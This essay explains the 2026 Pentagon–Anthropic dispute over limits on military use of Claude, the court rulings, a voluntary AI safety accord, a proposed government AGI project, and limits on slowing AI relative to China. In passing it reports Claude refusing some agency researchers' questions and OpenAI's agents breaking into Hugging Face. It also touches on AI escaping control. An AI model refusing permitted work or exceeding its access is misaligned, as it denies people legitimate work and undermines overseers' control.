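In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

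### What the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, including permission to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

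In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit on its use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first argument is about whether a product is safe for a particular job, while the second is mainly about civil liberties.

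Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and the military's suppliers. Or he might force it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

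Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified it, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

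The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a supplier's permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

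That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. But it does not explain why the housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the laws differ in whom they treat as a possible threat.

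| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Final ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to hear Anthropic first | Violated its right to due process | Harmless error |
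| Result | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation stands |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the military had installed it. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic could, but then dropped the claim. In his four-page memo, Michael also gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

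The appeals court accepted a broader idea of risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on two incidents. Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with some questions, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, though an earlier Republican president had appointed the dissenter.

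Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing, because the memo included complaints about Anthropic's public statements. The refusals are weak evidence, since the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge at the hearing called Claude "a fundamental black box". But that is true of every large AI model, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The majority's argument from the words "any person" is stronger, because they are much broader than "adversary".

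If the appeals ruling stands, it will give the Pentagon strong leverage over any supplier that restricts how the Pentagon uses its products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the law has traditionally targeted hostile or compromised suppliers but could now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with government needs.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case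 Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts but cannot enforce the wider ban. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He described much broader restrictions than the two limits in the California ruling.

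### Which restraints worked

Judge Lin suspended the most extreme measures on 26 March, less than four weeks after Trump's post. By then more than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. Without the injunction, many of those customers would probably have left before the case ended.

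Freedom of speech and association helped Anthropic find allies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google. It lists one outside brief supporting the government, by Thayer.

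Anthropic also had plenty of private customers and investors. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares on the Nasdaq, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have given in by the deadline.

Other restraints on the Pentagon also failed. Congress had required the defence secretary to consider less drastic measures before using the law at issue in the California case, but neither his letters to Congress nor the Pentagon's records described any. Competition between AI companies helped the Pentagon, which did not need Anthropic's agreement once it had another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor, and the contract may contain useful limits.

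These restraints therefore protected the company much better than they protected its safety rule. By June the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic with competitors in about two-thirds of the systems that had relied on it, according to MeriTalk. An AI company elsewhere could reasonably conclude that it can refuse the Pentagon and survive, but refusing is expensive and may not change what the military does.

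A Chinese company would have had few of these protections. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, but not over acts of state in areas such as national defence, and the Communist Party supervises the courts. Public criticism is also risky. Regulators halted the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group in 2020, ten days after Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. Anthropic, by contrast, criticised the Pentagon in February and completed a record share sale in November.

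Wealth is the only protection a large Chinese company might have, and it did not protect Alibaba, which has many private customers, from a crackdown. Courts and public support make it easier for a rich company to resist state pressure, and the American case would probably have gone very differently without them.

### A safety accord without legal force

The Trump administration has relied much more on voluntary promises to make AI companies safer. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as a plan for the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

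Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company could legally release a new model even if its auditor found it unsafe. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, they could pick lenient ones. Having the government pay the auditors might not prevent this, since many Chinese cities seem to have won over their centrally paid air pollution monitors by giving them other contracts.

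Trump has also refused to slow AI development. Days before the signing, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI. Voters can replace a president who ignores AI risks, but only if they care enough about those risks and another candidate takes them more seriously. The main US requirements to publish safety tests and report incidents come from a California law, not federal law.

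The national government seems able to influence AI model releases, including their timing, even without a comprehensive AI safety law. According to TechSpot, Anthropic reached an agreement with the administration in June 2026 that let the company release two models, Fable and Mythos, after a shutdown over security concerns. Companies and the public cannot easily predict or check decisions made by private agreement.

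### A government-run AI project

A democracy could also take control of AI development itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government could do this safely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she recommends seven features:

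1. Staff must report dangerous abilities quickly to the project's leaders, and the law protects those who raise concerns.
2. Both technical staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and work stops if the risk passes a set limit.
3. A board of technical experts has the legal power to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model.
4. Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
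5. A geopolitics division follows rival countries and prepares for crises, including theft of the model and attempts to seize power from within.
6. A research programme develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
7. The board limits how much authority AI systems have over further AI research.

The reporting plan is the most detailed. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a certain factor. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests after every twofold increase, Anthropic's after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's policy would require six rounds of tests, Anthropic's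 three and Google DeepMind's two.

She also suggests copying an American intelligence system for urgent warnings. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

A single project would have some advantages. It could end the race between American companies, and one decision could pause all frontier work in the country. It could also better protect models from theft by foreign governments. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that private companies may be unable to prevent such theft without government help.

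However, reports would go to the project's leaders, auditors and risk team, not to the public. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the public first heard about it from Hugging Face. A secret project could classify such an incident, and employees who told a journalist might go to prison. Similar secrecy endangered workers at Oak Ridge during the Manhattan Project. The whistleblower protections that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends would help, but mostly by getting information to others in the government.

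Concentrated power is just as serious a problem. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth because it was a private company with other customers. A laboratory inside the government would find it much harder to refuse an order to use its model for mass surveillance, and there would be no competing American laboratory to offer the public a different approach.

The plan's main protection against this is an independent board. But Hegseth skipped steps that Congress had required before he could exclude Anthropic, and the appeals court decided that this did not change the result. A board could lose its power in the same way if the government ignored it and the courts did nothing.

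A government-run project might therefore be safer than private development or considerably more dangerous, depending on whether its leaders wanted to be careful. In 2026 the Pentagon used its power to remove a safety limit, which is a reason to be pessimistic about whether they would.

### How much a lead over China allows

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If he is right, an authoritarian rival limits how careful a democracy can be, however well the democracy's own institutions work.

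The argument rests on the premises that China will not slow down, that it can keep progressing at the same speed even if the United States slows down, and that falling behind China would be worse than developing AI too quickly. Amodei also assumes that American companies would use the extra time to make AI safer.

If the first two premises hold, then

time until China catches up = L / (1 − s)

where L is the American lead in months and s is the speed of American progress as a share of its normal speed. With a lead of six months, the United States could stop completely for six months, work at half speed for a year or work at three-quarters speed for two years. The total delay is six months in each case.

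Beijing's rejection of a coordinated slowdown supports the first premise for now. The second is more doubtful, because Chinese companies learn from American research and may train on the answers of American models. If a share c of China's progress depends on American progress, the time becomes

L / ((1 − s)(1 − c))

If c were one half, a six-month lead would last two years at half speed instead of one year. Two years is too optimistic, because Chinese companies could still learn from six months of earlier American work before the slowdown affected them. Nobody has measured c, but Amodei's limit is probably somewhat too strict.

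The third premise depends on how likely advanced AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks this is likely has little reason to care whether the catastrophe starts in the United States or China, while someone who expects AI to be controllable should worry more about which government controls it. Amodei's limit makes most sense between these two positions, where control is difficult but a few extra months would help.

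The fourth premise is weak without binding rules. The leading American companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause dangerous work, and the White House accord does not require them to slow down.

Qian objects that no lead will ever seem large enough. In Washington, several people told her that tougher export controls would make the United States more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had consistently tested behind American ones for a year, yet people kept warning that China was about to win.

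She blames this partly on evidence that has little to do with the best models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of it. More electricity also cannot make up for a lack of advanced chips, so an American slowdown would not suddenly give China more computing power.

Qian's conversations are informal evidence, and a clear answer may exist even though she didn't hear one. Her objection also applies less to Amodei's basic argument than to people who want a larger lead before slowing down. By his reasoning, a country with a six-month lead can already slow down by up to six months.

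However, Amodei also wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". This conflicts with slowing down, because any delay that China does not match shrinks the lead. A government would have to decide how much of the lead to keep. Most recent estimates put the lead at four to eight months, so a government that wanted to keep three months could delay by one to five months. That four-month uncertainty is longer than some of the delays people might want.

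Export controls can increase the United States' lead by slowing China down. If American companies instead widen the lead by working faster, they also reach dangerous abilities sooner, which could use up the time they hoped to gain for safety work.

Even if Amodei is right, competition with China limits only safety measures that cause significant delay. The United States could keep most of its lead while requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, protect employees who speak to the press and publish audit results. It has imposed few such requirements nationally, and competition with China is not a good explanation for that.

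Some longer delays might be possible if each country could verify what the other was doing. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests building controls into AI chips to check whether countries are keeping an agreement. If the controls worked and both governments accepted them, the United States could slow down without giving up its lead. Neither government currently wants such an agreement, but the controls would take time to develop, so there is a good case for starting work on them before either government wants one.
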